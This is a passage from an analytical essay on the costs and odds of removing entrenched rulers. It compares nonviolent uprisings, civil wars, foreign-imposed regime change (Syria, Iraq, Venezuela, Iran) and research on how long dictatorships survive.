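Chenoweth argues that nonviolent campaigns remain more likely to succeed than violent ones after allowing for the type of regime, its repression and its military strength. They reject the idea that nonviolent campaigns arise or win mainly where regimes are weak or unwilling to kill. Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin (2021), in *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, similarly dispute the common belief that a sufficiently ruthless government can always defeat unarmed opponents, citing the Iranian revolution of 1978–79 among their counterexamples.

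These replies show that a brutal government can lose to an unarmed movement, but they don't solve the selection problem. Statistical controls can only compare governments that faced a campaign, so they leave out a dictatorship that has prevented every campaign for seventy years.

Outsiders are bad at recognising which dictatorships are closed. Chenoweth lists Pinochet's Chile, Honecker's East Germany and Mubarak's Egypt among the regimes that looked stable and then fell to nonviolent movements. People living under a dictator hide their opinions, so a country can look quiet shortly before an uprising, and the absence of protest is weak evidence that protest would fail. Botswana was similarly hard to judge before 2024, because its ruling party had never lost a general election and observers couldn't tell whether it would accept defeat.

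The outcome also depends on the time frame. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) describes a study of 96 episodes of democratic decline between 1900 and 2019, nearly 70 per cent of which ended in full authoritarian rule. Other studies found that most democracies that broke down this way later recovered, especially in the last thirty years.

Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria took much longer to fall than the one or two years that the datasets allow. Assad used the army against a nonviolent movement in 2011, and in 2020 Chenoweth still listed his regime among the most resilient. Armed rebels launched an offensive in late November 2024 and took Damascus less than two weeks later.

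## What does removing a ruler by force cost?

Voters in a stable democracy can normally remove a government without anyone dying. Removing a ruler by force may kill anywhere from a few hundred to several hundred thousand people, and the survivors may lose their homes and much of their income.

### How long wars last and how many people die

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) keeps one of the main public records of wars. It counts a fight between two sides over who governs a country or controls a territory as an armed conflict if at least one side is a government and at least 25 people die in battle in a year. Wars over government vary widely in length and deaths. In Costa Rica in 1948, rebels won in about six weeks, and about 2,000 people died. Angola's civil war lasted, with pauses, from 1975 to 2002, killed several hundred thousand people, and left the ruling party in power.

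*Conflict Trends* (Rustad 2026) reports about 153,000 battle deaths in the 65 conflicts that involved a state in 2025, an average of about 2,350 each. The typical conflict killed far fewer people, because the wars in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza accounted for much of the total. Of those three wars, only Sudan's is mainly over who governs the country.

In Stephan and Chenoweth's data, the average nonviolent campaign lasted about three years and the average violent one about nine. The nine-year average includes wars of secession, which can go on for decades without threatening the government in the capital.

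Counts of battle deaths also leave out many of the people a war kills. UCDP counts the deliberate killing of civilians separately, and Gunnarsson (2026), in *UCDP*, reports about 76,500 such deaths in 2025, more than five times as many as the year before. Neither count includes people who die because a hospital has closed or they have no clean water. When Nigerian forces besieged the breakaway state of Biafra in the late 1960s, hunger and disease killed far more people than the fighting did.

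Researchers can estimate these indirect deaths only by comparing the wartime death rate with what it would have been without the war, and the results are often controversial. A survey published in The Lancet in 2006 estimated that the Iraq war had killed more than 650,000 people, directly or indirectly. According to New Lines' *Tallying Syria's War Dead*, people still dispute the survey's methods nearly twenty years later.

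### Lost income

*The Economic Costs of Civil War* (Costalli, Moretti and Pischedda, 2014) compares each of 20 countries at war with a "synthetic" version of itself, a weighted average of other countries that resembled it before the war. This is a better baseline than the country's pre-war income, because the economy might have grown or shrunk without the war. During the war years, income per head was on average 17.5 per cent lower than in the synthetic version. At that rate, a nine-year war would cost the average person about 1.6 years of income, before counting any losses after the fighting ends.

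In the published version of the study, Costalli, Moretti and Pischedda (2017) also report "remarkable variation across cases" around the average, with larger losses in ethnically divided countries. They think these countries lose more because business there depends on trust between groups, which civil war destroys.

Studies of other wars give quite different numbers. Naked Capitalism's *The Economic Consequences of War* (2022) describes a larger study, including wars between states, which found that income per head was more than seven percentage points below the comparison in the year after a war on a country's own territory. *Ethnic Conflicts, Civil War, and Economic Growth* (Spruk, Kešeljević and Nikolić, 2026) estimates losses of 38 per cent across the regions of the former Yugoslavia, where people fought mainly over territory. The method is weak in the same way in all three studies, because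 a country heading for war may also have been heading for an economic crisis that the comparison countries avoided.

### Mass killings during uprisings

In *Nonviolent Resistance and Prevention of Mass Killings During Popular Uprisings*, Perkoski and Chenoweth (2018) examined how often governments respond to uprisings with mass killings, which they defined as sustained events in which government-led forces intentionally kill at least 1,000 civilians. Their data cover 308 uprisings between 1955 and 2013 that aimed to overthrow a leader, break away from a state or expel a foreign power.

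Mass killings occurred in 92 of the 135 violent uprisings (68 per cent) and 40 of the 173 nonviolent ones (23 per cent). The gap widens if we count mass killings per success, because violent campaigns succeed less often (26 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for nonviolent ones, in Chenoweth's longer dataset). At those rates, there would be about 26 mass killings for every ten successful violent campaigns and four or five for every ten successful nonviolent ones. This estimate is rough because the two datasets cover different years.

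Perkoski and Chenoweth suggest that a ruler who faces armed rebels may expect to die if he loses, so he has little reason to hold back. A ruler who faces unarmed crowds can more easily leave office alive, and he has to worry that his soldiers will refuse to shoot. Armed campaigns also last longer, which leaves more time for a massacre.

They then estimated how other conditions change the risk:

- Campaigns to remove a government were over ten times as likely to meet a mass killing as campaigns over territory.
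- Support from a foreign state raised the risk about 25 times if only the campaign received it, 5 times if only the government did, and 21 times if both did.
- Nonviolent movements that persuaded soldiers to defect had up to 88 per cent lower odds of a mass killing.
- The risk was higher under military and one-party regimes, under long-serving leaders, in populous countries, and where the state discriminated against particular groups.

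The multiples presumably refer to odds, because Perkoski and Chenoweth used logistic regression. Multiplying the odds by 25 would raise a 10 per cent risk to about 74 per cent. They fitted their model to uprisings from 1970 to 1999 and checked how well it predicted mass killings from 2000 to 2013. The most useful predictor was a mass killing in the previous five years. They write that recent coup attempts are associated with a higher risk, but their list of predictors links them to a lower one.

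This evidence does not prove that taking up arms or accepting foreign help causes mass killings. Foreign governments may send weapons because a massacre has already begun. Perkoski and Chenoweth also acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out that nonviolent movements arise under more lenient governments.

Sometimes large-scale killing begins before the armed rebellion does. Syria's protests began in March 2011 in the southern city of Deraa and were mostly peaceful for months. According to reports that Perkoski and Chenoweth cite, 2,019 people had died by August. Many protesters then took up arms, and another 8,195 people died in the first half of 2012. A researcher who classes the whole uprising as violent will count it as evidence that violent campaigns provoke mass killings, although large-scale killing was one of the reasons the uprising became violent.

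### Syria's war

Both sides depended on foreign help. Russia, Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah fought for Assad, while Turkey, the United States and several Gulf states armed or financed various rebels. An American-led coalition also bombed Islamic State, a jihadist group that had seized much of eastern Syria. By 2020 Assad had recovered most of the country.

The rebels who overthrew Bashar al-Assad, led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), attacked on 27 November 2024. Daily Sabah's *Syria marks 2 years since offensive that reshaped nation's future* reports that government and Russian air strikes killed at least 81 civilians in the first six days but failed to stop the advance. According to CNews' *Syrie : il y a un an, Bachar al-Assad était renversé* (2025), one city after another fell without resistance from the Syrian army, and Assad's foreign allies abandoned him.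 He fled to Russia on 8 December.

The United Nations (UN) estimates that the war killed 306,887 civilians in its first ten years, about 1.5 per cent of the population (UN News, 2022). Eight lists of the dead documented 143,350 of these deaths in detail, and UN statisticians estimated the rest partly from how much the lists overlapped. If one list has 1,000 names, another has 800, and 400 names are on both, the second list includes 40 per cent of the people on the first. If it includes the same share of everyone who died, the total is 800 / 0.4, or 2,000 deaths, of which 600 are on neither list. The actual model was more elaborate and gave a range of 281,443 to 337,971.

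The UN figure excludes fighters. Researchers cited by Context think 250,000 of them died in the same ten years. The figure also excludes people who died for lack of food, clean water or medical care, and prisoners whose deaths were unconfirmed. The Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group, told New Lines that more than 110,000 prisoners were still unaccounted for after the jails opened.

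Another monitor, the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, counts fighters as well as civilians. Arab News' *Syrian civil war killed more than 528,500* (2025) reports the Observatory's total at the end of 2024. The Observatory's own *Syrian Revolution 13 years on* gave a higher total of 617,910 in March 2024, but the Observatory had names for only 507,567 of them, so the later figure probably covers only the dead it could name.

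The war drove more than 11 million people from their homes, 7.4 million of them within Syria, according to UN figures in Arab News' *Over 60,000 Syrians returned home from displacement camps since January*. The World Bank (2025) estimated that the conflict had damaged nearly a third of the country's pre-war buildings, infrastructure and other capital, and that rebuilding would cost $216 billion. North Press Agency's *World Bank estimates $216 Billion needed to rebuild Syria* gives a range of $140 billion to $345 billion for the rebuilding cost and reports that the Syrian economy shrank by 53 per cent between 2010 and 2022.

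### Was Assad's power reversed?

The war ended Assad's rule and his family's regime, which had lasted more than fifty years. UN officials told the Security Council that nearly 4 million people had gone home by November 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN*. But more than 730,000 were still living in camps.

The killing continued after December 2024. In March 2025, attacks by Assad loyalists on the new government's forces set off massacres on the coast, mainly of Alawites, Assad's religious minority. *Violations against civilians in the coastal and western-central regions*, a report by the UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria, puts the death toll at about 1,400. In July, fighting and massacres in the southern province of Suwayda killed more than 1,700 people and displaced nearly 200,000, according to UN News (2026).

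The Syrian Observatory counted nearly 11,000 deaths between Assad's fall and early October 2025, as The New Region's *Nearly 11,000 people killed in Syria since Assad's fall* (2025) reports. It had counted 6,777 in all of 2024, so by its figures the first ten months after the war were deadlier than its last year. The Syrian Network for Human Rights gives a much lower figure for 2025 in *The Death of 3666 Individuals Including 328 Children and 312 Women* (2026). That total looks low, since the two UN inquiries alone account for about 3,100 deaths.

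Syrians also still have no ordinary way to remove their new rulers. HTS took office by capturing Damascus and gave its own people key posts, although a more diverse transitional government followed in March 2025 (Hanna, 2026, *Is Syria on the right path?*). The HTS leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became president. The plan was to adopt a permanent constitution and hold an election by 2030, but the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Two years on* finds that this timetable no longer appears to be on the agenda. Parliament first met in July 2026 and has little influence, while important state bodies report directly to the president.

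Nationwide protests in September 2026 forced the new government to reverse part of a diesel price increase. That is more than protesters could expect under Assad, but much less than the power to dismiss a president.

Reversing Assad's power took thirteen years and over half a million lives, and nobody yet knows whether voters will be able to remove his successor. A dataset that codes his power as "reversed" would be accurate about him and his regime but would omit all of this.

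### What usually follows a violent overthrow

Most successful armed rebellions have not led to democracy. In Stephan and Chenoweth's 2011 book, a country had a 57 per cent chance of being a democracy five years after a successful nonviolent campaign, but less than a 6 per cent chance after a successful violent one. Civil war followed within ten years in about 42 per cent of countries after a violent campaign, compared with 28 per cent after a nonviolent one.

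Violence itself probably does some of this damage. A rebel army that captures the capital can govern without seeking votes. Its commanders are used to being obeyed, and its soldiers may expect rewards. Yoweri Museveni took power in Uganda in 1986 after a five-year guerrilla war and was still president forty years later.

War can also create enemies who were not fighting before. In the Central African Republic, Seleka, an alliance of mostly Muslim rebels, overthrew the president in March 2013, about three months after starting its offensive. Some of its fighters then attacked civilians. Christian militias formed in response and attacked Muslims, and the violence became much worse than it had been during the overthrow.

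But the countries where only war can remove a ruler tend to have poor prospects anyway. Hanna writes that Syria's intelligence agencies and ruling party had made decisions outside the formal institutions for decades. A peaceful movement that removed Assad in 2011 would have inherited the same agencies and weak parliament.

Costa Rica's case also suggests that starting conditions matter. The country had a long record of contested elections before 1948, and the rebels went to war after its congress annulled an opposition victory. Their leader, José Figueres, abolished the army and handed power to the rightful winner after eighteen months. Costa Rica has been a democracy ever since.

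Violence and bad starting conditions probably both contribute, but we cannot tell from these comparisons how much is due to each. The difference between 57 and 6 per cent therefore does not measure the effect of choosing violence.

### One grade, very different costs

Costa Rica's government in 1948 and Assad's in 2012 might both get the grade "reversible only by force". But more than 200 times as many people died in removing Assad's, so the grade is of little use without estimates of how many people would die, how long removal would take and how likely it would be to succeed.

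Even for a single ruler, an estimate of what removal will take depends on when someone makes it. By November 2024, removing Assad took twelve more days of fighting. In March 2011, the people deciding whether to march could not know that it would take thirteen years. They also had to consider that a campaign can fail, leaving people dead and the ruler in power.

The prospect of such losses stops many people from rebelling. In 1982 the forces of Assad's father, Hafez, killed thousands of people, perhaps tens of thousands, while crushing an Islamist revolt in the city of Hama. Syria then had no nationwide uprising for 29 years. Death tolls, like success rates, come only from places where people rebelled, so the average could understate how many people would die in removing the most feared rulers.

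Rulers elsewhere have used Syria as a warning. When Algerians began marching against President Abdelaziz Bouteflika in February 2019, his prime minister reminded them that Syria's protests had also begun with flowers and ended in blood. Algerians also remembered their own civil war in the 1990s, which may have killed more than 100,000 people. They kept marching anyway, the army turned against Bouteflika, and he resigned in April after almost no bloodshed.

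## Can outside powers remove entrenched rulers?

When a ruler's army stays loyal, unlike Algeria's in 2019, his opponents sometimes look to another country's army. Tanzania's army drove Idi Amin out of Uganda in April 1979, less than six months after he invaded Tanzania.

Foreign-imposed regime change is the removal of a state's leader or political system by another state, through force or the threat of it. It is uncommon. Foreign intervention accounts for only 16 of the 303 falls from power in Svolik's count of authoritarian leaders, or about one for every 290 years of dictatorship. At that rate, a dictator who would otherwise rule for twenty years has about a 7 per cent chance of losing power this way, roughly half his chance of falling to an uprising.

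In *Catastrophic Success* (2021), Alexander Downes studied about 120 cases of foreign-imposed regime change between 1816 and 2008. He separates three forms, according to a review by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). The intervener may remove only the leader, remove the leader and build new institutions, or restore an earlier regime. Haiti in 1994 is an example of restoration. Its military rulers gave up power when an American invasion force was already on its way, and the elected president they had overthrown returned from exile.

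An intervention can remove a ruler without giving the intervener what it wanted. Saddam Hussein lost Baghdad three weeks after the American-led invasion of Iraq began in March 2003, but a civil war followed. Downes studied only completed removals, so his results cover what happens afterwards, not how often attempts succeed. Some attempts fail completely. The United States backed an invasion of Cuba by exiles in 1961 and repeatedly plotted to kill Fidel Castro, who held power until illness made him step aside in 2006.

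### What usually follows

According to PRIO, Downes found that imposed regime changes tend to lead to civil war, the violent removal of the new leader, or conflict between the intervener and the country it invaded. The risk was especially high when the intervener changed only the leader. PRIO's only criticism of the statistics is that Downes could have been more selective about which cases to include.

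In his 2011 essay *Regime Change Doesn't Work* (available from Bunk), Downes wrote that more than 40 per cent of target countries have a civil war within ten years. A country with a 2 per cent risk of civil war each year would have about an 18 per cent chance over the same period. One of his examples is Hungary in 1919, where a Romanian invasion unseated the Communist government of Béla Kun and his successor's "White Terror" killed roughly 5,000 people. Much of that killing was one-sided, so a stricter definition of civil war might exclude it and produce a lower figure.

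Leaders installed by foreign powers are often insecure. Downes (2021), in the book chapter *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change and the Survival of Leaders*, argues that they are more likely to lose power through force or the threat of it, particularly if the intervener paid little attention to the institutions around them.

Interveners usually hope for at least a friendly government. Downes and O'Rourke, in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, found that regime change damages relations between the intervener and the target country more often than it improves them. An essay for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international history, questions the statistical evidence for this finding.

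Establishing democracy is even harder. Monten and Downes, in *Forced to Be Free*, examined seventy foreign-imposed regime changes in the twentieth century. They found that interveners who sponsored elections and other democratic reforms had little success unless the country was already economically developed, fairly homogeneous and experienced in representative government. In a review for ISSF, the political scientist Mark Peceny points out that many scholars had made similar arguments before, but without such a large new set of cases. He also reports that merely installing a new leader seldom led to democracy, even when the intervener was a democracy.

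### A disagreement about civil war

Peic and Reiter (2011), in *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change, State Power and Civil War Onset, 1920–2004*, used a form of regression designed for rare events to estimate when civil wars begin. They found that foreign-imposed regime change led to civil war almost only when it came with a war between states and also changed the country's political institutions. Even when both conditions held, civil war did not always follow.

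They attribute this to the damage war does to a state's infrastructural power, its ability to carry out decisions throughout its territory. Tax offices close and police officers stop turning up for work, so rebels can organise. New institutions make this worse because the people who lose their positions have a reason to fight. E-International Relations' *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change* reports that civil war becomes eight times more likely when regime change follows a war between states.

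Downes considers it especially risky to replace only the leader, while Peic and Reiter find that civil war rarely follows unless the institutions change as well. The studies cover different periods, and PRIO's summary of Downes combines civil war with other bad outcomes, such as a coup against the new leader. These differences may explain some of the disagreement. But interveners still lack clear advice, because the policy that seems to offer the best chance of democracy may also carry the higher risk of war.

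### Scattered armies and leaders with two masters

Downes proposes two mechanisms. In the first, the defeated army disintegrates. Soldiers go home with their weapons, training and often a grievance, and some later fight the new government. In May 2003 the American-led authority in Iraq dissolved the army, leaving several hundred thousand men jobless, and many former soldiers joined the insurgency. In Afghanistan, Taliban fighters scattered to their villages or crossed into Pakistan in late 2001 and were fighting again within a few years.

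In the second mechanism, the installed leader has to satisfy both the foreign power that put him in office and the people he governs, who may want opposite things. Shah Shuja, whom Britain installed as ruler of Afghanistan in 1839, depended on British troops and money. Afghans rose against the British in 1841 and killed Shah Shuja in 1842. Laurent Kabila broke with his foreign backers instead. Rwanda and Uganda had helped him overthrow Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), in 1997. Many Congolese resented the Rwandan officers around Kabila, and in July 1998 he ordered them out. Rwanda and Uganda invaded within weeks, and Kabila survived only because Angola and Zimbabwe sent troops to help him.

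The second mechanism helps explain why replacing only the leader goes badly. A new leader with working courts, ministries and police can win support at home without relying on his foreign patron, but one who has only the patron's backing must disappoint either the patron or people at home.

Germany and Japan are exceptions to the first mechanism. The Allies disbanded their armies in 1945, which put millions of trained men out of uniform, but neither country had a serious insurgency. Both had been totally defeated, and the Japanese emperor had personally told his people to stop fighting. The Allies also had millions of soldiers in Germany when the war ended, whereas the United States had about 150,000 in Iraq. A disbanded army seems to be dangerous mainly when nobody else controls the country.

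### Why Germany and Japan were different

Supporters of the invasion of Iraq often cited West Germany and Japan as proof that outsiders can turn a dictatorship into a democracy. The table compares those two countries with three later cases, using the conditions that Monten and Downes consider important.

| Country | Economy | Earlier representative government | Social divisions | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
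| West Germany | Industrial, damaged by war | Weimar Republic, 1919–33 | Few ethnic divisions | Lasting democracy |
| Japan | Industrial, damaged by war | Party governments in the 1920s | Few ethnic divisions | Lasting democracy |
| Afghanistan | Among the world's poorest | Elected parliament, 1965–73 | Deep ethnic divisions | Insurgency; the Taliban returned in 2021 |
| Iraq | Oil income, but ruined by wars and sanctions | Weak parliament until 1958 | Deep religious and ethnic divisions | Civil war; competitive but troubled elections |
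| Libya | Fairly rich from oil | Limited elections in the 1950s and 1960s | Regional and tribal divisions | A second civil war from 2014; rival governments |

In West Germany, the Western Allies were partly restoring a democracy that Germans had already built. The first chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, had been mayor of Cologne until the Nazis removed him in 1933, and some of the parties that competed in the 1949 election dated from the Weimar years.

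Libya fits less well. It was much richer than Afghanistan, and nearly all Libyans share a religion and most share a language. But foreign countries made little attempt to build institutions there. In 2011 they bombed Muammar Qaddafi's forces while Libyan rebels fought on the ground, but sent no occupying army. Libya might have failed because of its history, because of the lack of outside help afterwards, or because its militias kept their weapons.

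East Germany had the same language and Weimar past as West Germany and a similar economy, but the Soviet Union occupied it and installed a dictatorship that lasted forty years. These conditions were therefore not enough without an occupier that wanted democracy.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq made the country's rulers easier to remove, but it led to more deaths than most people would have accepted in advance. Iraqis had no peaceful way to dismiss Saddam Hussein before the invasion. Since 2005, several prime ministers have left office after elections or under pressure from parliament.

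### Interveners choose their targets

All these studies face the problem that governments do not pick countries to invade at random. To see how much this could distort the results, suppose half of all fragile countries and a tenth of stable ones have a civil war within ten years, whether or not anyone invades them. If 20 per cent of countries are fragile, 18 per cent of all countries will have a civil war. But if 70 per cent of the countries that interveners choose are fragile, 38 per cent of the targets will have one. That is close to Downes's figure, even though intervention has no effect in this example.

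Researchers such as Peic and Reiter try to deal with this by controlling for factors such as income and earlier conflict, but they cannot control for everything the intervener knew. In Libya, a civil war had already begun when NATO intervened, so the war helped cause the intervention.

Selection also affects the evidence on whether interventions remove rulers, because governments prefer to attack rulers they expect to beat. The quick collapse of Saddam Hussein's government is therefore a poor guide to how an invasion of North Korea would go. Monten and Downes warn, based on the choice of targets, that future interventions are likely to be in poor and divided countries, where democracy is least likely to follow.

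### Venezuela without Maduro

In an overnight operation on 3 January 2026, American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro and his wife in Venezuela and took them to the United States to face drug charges. Maduro had stayed in office even though the opposition candidate, Edmundo González, appears to have won the 2024 election.

The United States backed Maduro's own vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, rather than installing González, according to Seelke in the Congressional Research Service report *Venezuela's Post-Maduro Political Transition and U.S. Policy*. Rodríguez became acting president, and her brother still leads the National Assembly. According to the report's August 2026 edition, Diosdado Cabello, who arguably controls the civilian militias, is still interior minister although he is under indictment in the United States, and Rodríguez replaced the defence minister with a former head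 of military intelligence whom critics accuse of grave abuses. Some analysts call the result "normalization without transition".

Within days of the operation, Downes suggested that it might prove to be more a decapitation than a full regime change, in comments quoted in Defense Priorities' *Trump’s new imperialism recalls a dark period of U.S.-led regime change* (2026). Eleven months later that description still fits, because the ruler is gone but his regime remains.

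The regime has changed its behaviour, though. It has released some political prisoners, passed an amnesty law and cut back its ties with Cuba and Iran. The United States sells Venezuela's oil, pays the proceeds into accounts it controls, and passes money on to the acting government. Venezuelans therefore live under two powers they cannot vote out, the regime and the US government.

Elections are supposed to follow. Infobae's *Rubio ve cerca la creación de un consejo electoral* (2026) reports that in November Secretary of State Marco Rubio set out the order of events. A new Supreme Court should take office in mid-December, followed soon afterwards by a new electoral council. The council would declare the presidency vacant, and an election would then have to take place within six months. Seelke reports that American officials have mentioned late 2027 or early 2028.

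Rodríguez has promised elections but refuses to name a date. In October she told Venezuelans that she was the right person to lead the process because she knows the state from the inside (quoted in MercoPress, *Soy la persona adecuada*, 2026). Opposition leader María Corina Machado, who returned from exile that month, wants a presidential vote in 2027, but her movement is not part of the talks (Fakti.bg, *Machado calls for elections in Venezuela in 2027*). President Trump has proposed making Venezuela the 51st American state, with a governor instead of a president.

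Venezuela tests the disagreement about civil war. The army held together and the institutions stayed in place, so Peic and Reiter's results imply a low risk. Some observers had predicted chaos if anyone removed Maduro by force, but it had not come by August. However, Rodríguez is in the position Downes describes. Trump reportedly warned that she would face worse than Maduro if she did not cooperate, and her cooperation has already divided her own party. Downes counts civil wars over ten years, so it is far too early to say who is right.

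The United States might have done in Venezuela what it did in Panama. It invaded Panama in December 1989, and General Manuel Noriega surrendered two weeks later and was taken to Florida for trial on drug charges. The United States installed Guillermo Endara, who had apparently won an election that Noriega annulled. Panama abolished its army, and in 1994 Noriega's old party won a fair election and took over peacefully. Panama was much smaller than Venezuela and had American bases, so the same approach might have gone badly in Venezuela, although Venezuela also had an apparent election winner to install.

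### Iran without Khamenei

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and on the first day they killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. *An Unlearned Lesson* (Jackson, 2026) recounts that Trump told Iranians to take over their government once the bombing was finished. The policy paper *Killing the Leader, Not the Regime* (Rajan, 2026) notes that the stated aims kept shifting between regime change and destroying Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. This makes the war hard to judge by its aims, but Iranians have not taken over their government.

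Iran's clerical Assembly of Experts chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him on 8 March. ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei* reports that he has not appeared in public since, although he issued a written message on 26 November. Officials say he is alive and in charge.

Other people can evidently run Iran in the supreme leader's place. Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader* describes six men who dominate decisions, most of them current or former commanders. They include the head of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's principal military force, and two civilians, the president and the foreign minister. An analyst at Chatham House, a London think tank, says that Iran no longer has a clear final arbiter. Enforcement of the veil has weakened, and the executive makes appointments that once needed the supreme leader's approval.

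This outcome was foreseeable. Drezner's *Good Tactics Do Not Add Up to a Strategy on Iran* cites a Reuters report that the CIA thought hardliners from the Guards could replace Khamenei if the operation killed him. Drezner adds that Iran's repressive institutions have had more than forty years to develop, which makes them less dependent on any one man.

Iran's regime may still fall. *Iran at a domestic stalemate* (Khatiri 2026), published by an outlet hostile to the Iranian government, describes a naval blockade and official inflation of almost 90 per cent a year, and reports that a senior official worries about another uprising. If one succeeds, researchers will have to judge how much the bombing contributed.

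Khamenei was 86, so he would probably have died within the next decade anyway. Foreign force removed him somewhat earlier but left in place the system that chose his successor.

### When no outsider will come

Nuclear weapons are the most obvious barrier to foreign removal. No state has ever overthrown the government of a nuclear-armed state by force. A ruler's threat to use nuclear weapons over a border dispute may not be believable, because he would be risking his own survival for a small gain. If an invader means to remove him, he no longer has that reason for restraint. Even a 5 per cent chance that he would kill a million people amounts to 50,000 expected deaths, in addition to those from conventional fighting.

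Qaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 and lost power eight years later while NATO was bombing his troops. North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their nuclear weapons. The record is less conclusive than they suggest, because nuclear-armed states usually have other protection too. North Korea's artillery could already shell Seoul before its first nuclear test in 2006, and nobody had invaded the country since the 1953 armistice.

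Nuclear weapons also protect a ruler only from other states. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads when it collapsed in 1991.

A weaker ruler may rely on a powerful ally. In October 1950, American-led forces captured Pyongyang and seemed about to end Kim Il Sung's rule in North Korea. China then sent hundreds of thousands of soldiers across the border and saved him, and his grandson governs the country today. Such protection can end, as it did for Assad in 2024 when his allies stopped fighting for him. Even without nuclear weapons, a ruler may also be able to hurt an attacker. Before the war, a commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, warned that Iran, unlike Venezuela, could strike nearby American forces and try to block the Strait of Hormuz.

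Foreign governments often could remove a ruler but do not want to. Cambodia's Khmer Rouge killed well over a million people from 1975, but no country intervened until Vietnam invaded at the end of 1978. Vietnam did so largely because the Khmer Rouge kept attacking Vietnamese villages. Amin likewise fell because he had attacked a neighbour. A dictator who mistreats only his own people gives other governments much less reason to act.

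International law is meant to discourage outside powers from removing rulers by force. The United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force against another state except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation, and it makes no exception for removing a dictator. Each of the Council's five permanent members can veto an authorisation, so the Council will not approve an attack on any of them or on an ally they are determined to protect. Powerful states have sometimes ignored the prohibition, but it makes it harder for them to find allies, bases and money.

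Despite all of these barriers, a foreign state might still act if circumstances changed. That would be impossible under what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, because no foreign state would be left. No such order has existed, so this conclusion rests on reasoning rather than observation. But foreign states could lose the ability to remove entrenched rulers well before a singleton emerged. If two nuclear-armed blocs divided the world, neither could safely overthrow the other's rulers, and people in each bloc would have to remove their rulers themselves.

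## Has any concentration of power ever proved permanent?

The Ottoman family ruled for more than six hundred years, until Turkish nationalists abolished the sultanate in 1922. A closed group of noble families governed Venice for five centuries, until Napoleon's army arrived in 1797. Only regimes that still exist could prove permanent, and nobody knows how long those will last.

Modern dictatorships are much younger. The Soviet regime lasted 74 years, and Mexico's PRI ruled for 71. North Korea's regime, which dates from 1948, and Communist China's, which dates from 1949, have now outlasted both. Individual rulers rarely last nearly as long. Kim Il Sung ruled North Korea for 46 years, and Fidel Castro ruled Cuba for about 47.

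### How long dictatorships last

*Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (Magaloni, 2008) estimated how long different types of dictatorship survived between 1950 and 2000. In a single-party regime, the ruling party holds every seat in the legislature. In a hegemonic-party regime, the ruling party lets other parties win some seats but keeps control of the government.

| Type of regime | Survived beyond 10 years | Half had ended after |
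|---|---|---|
| Military | Under 10% | 5 years |
| Hegemonic-party | About 75% | 20 years |
| Single-party | 95% | 30 years |

In Magaloni's explanation, dictators struggle to make a believable promise to share power. A dictator offers powerful colleagues a share in return for their loyalty, but once they give up plotting they are weak, and he can take it back. A party that controls promotions, and that everyone expects to last, makes the offer more believable. In Mexico, the PRI's founder, Plutarco Elías Calles, ruled out re-election for presidents, so ambitious politicians could wait six years for their turn instead of trying to kill the president.

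The thirty-year figure is only a rough guide. Magaloni also reports that about 5 per cent of single-party regimes changed type each year, and at that rate half would have changed type within fourteen years. A change of type also does not always mean that anyone lost power. Many single-party regimes became hegemonic-party regimes in the 1990s by legalising opposition. Tanzania did this in 1992, and the party that had governed since independence stayed in office.

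Magaloni's yearly figures also allow a direct test for permanence. An irreversible dictatorship would be an absorbing state, meaning a condition that nothing ever leaves. She found that no type of dictatorship is an absorbing state.

However, a few regimes within a type could be permanent. Suppose 95 out of 100 dictatorships have a 5 per cent risk of ending each year and the other five have none. After fifty years, about seven of the ordinary regimes would remain alongside the five permanent ones. An observer would see about twelve old dictatorships and have no way to tell which ones were permanent.

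### When a dictator dies

Every ruler eventually dies, but Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) argue in *When Dictators Die* that a dictator's death in office seldom creates an opening for change. They studied all 79 dictators who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. Their summary in Good Authority, *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016), reports that 87 per cent of the regimes were still in power the following year and 76 per cent five years later, compared with 43 and 32 per cent after other kinds of exit.

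Most dictatorships survive when the leader dies in office, probably because he leaves behind people who had chosen to support him and who can keep their privileges if they agree on a successor quickly. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, the chairman of the Senate should have taken over under the constitution, but power passed smoothly to the prime minister instead. About 22 per cent of regimes without a strong party or military to manage the succession collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6 per cent of the others.

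Comparing a ruler's death with other exits understates the danger it poses to the regime, because an uprising that drives out a ruler is often meant to end the regime as well. It seems more useful to compare a death with an ordinary year. In Magaloni's data, about 6 per cent of dictatorships changed type or became democratic in an average year. In the data on rulers' deaths, 13 per cent of regimes had ended by the year after the death. Over five years the difference disappears, with 24 per cent of regimes ending after a death, compared with the roughly 28 per cent implied by the ordinary rate. The two datasets define regimes differently, but together they suggest that a ruler's death briefly puts a regime in extra danger.

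Even when a dictator's death ends the regime, another dictatorship usually follows. Based on the reported percentages, only about three of the 79 deaths had led to democracy by the following year.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, looked separately at dictators who had ruled for at least twenty years and left office after the Cold War. Death was their most common exit, at 31 per cent, followed by popular revolt at 24 per cent and coups at 10 per cent. Democracy followed in 24 per cent of cases, half the rate for dictators who had ruled for less than twenty years. But repression tended to ease over the next five years, perhaps because it had risen unusually high near the end of their rule.

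More dictators may rule into old age in future. Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that dictators' average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55.

### Would it matter if dictators stopped ageing?

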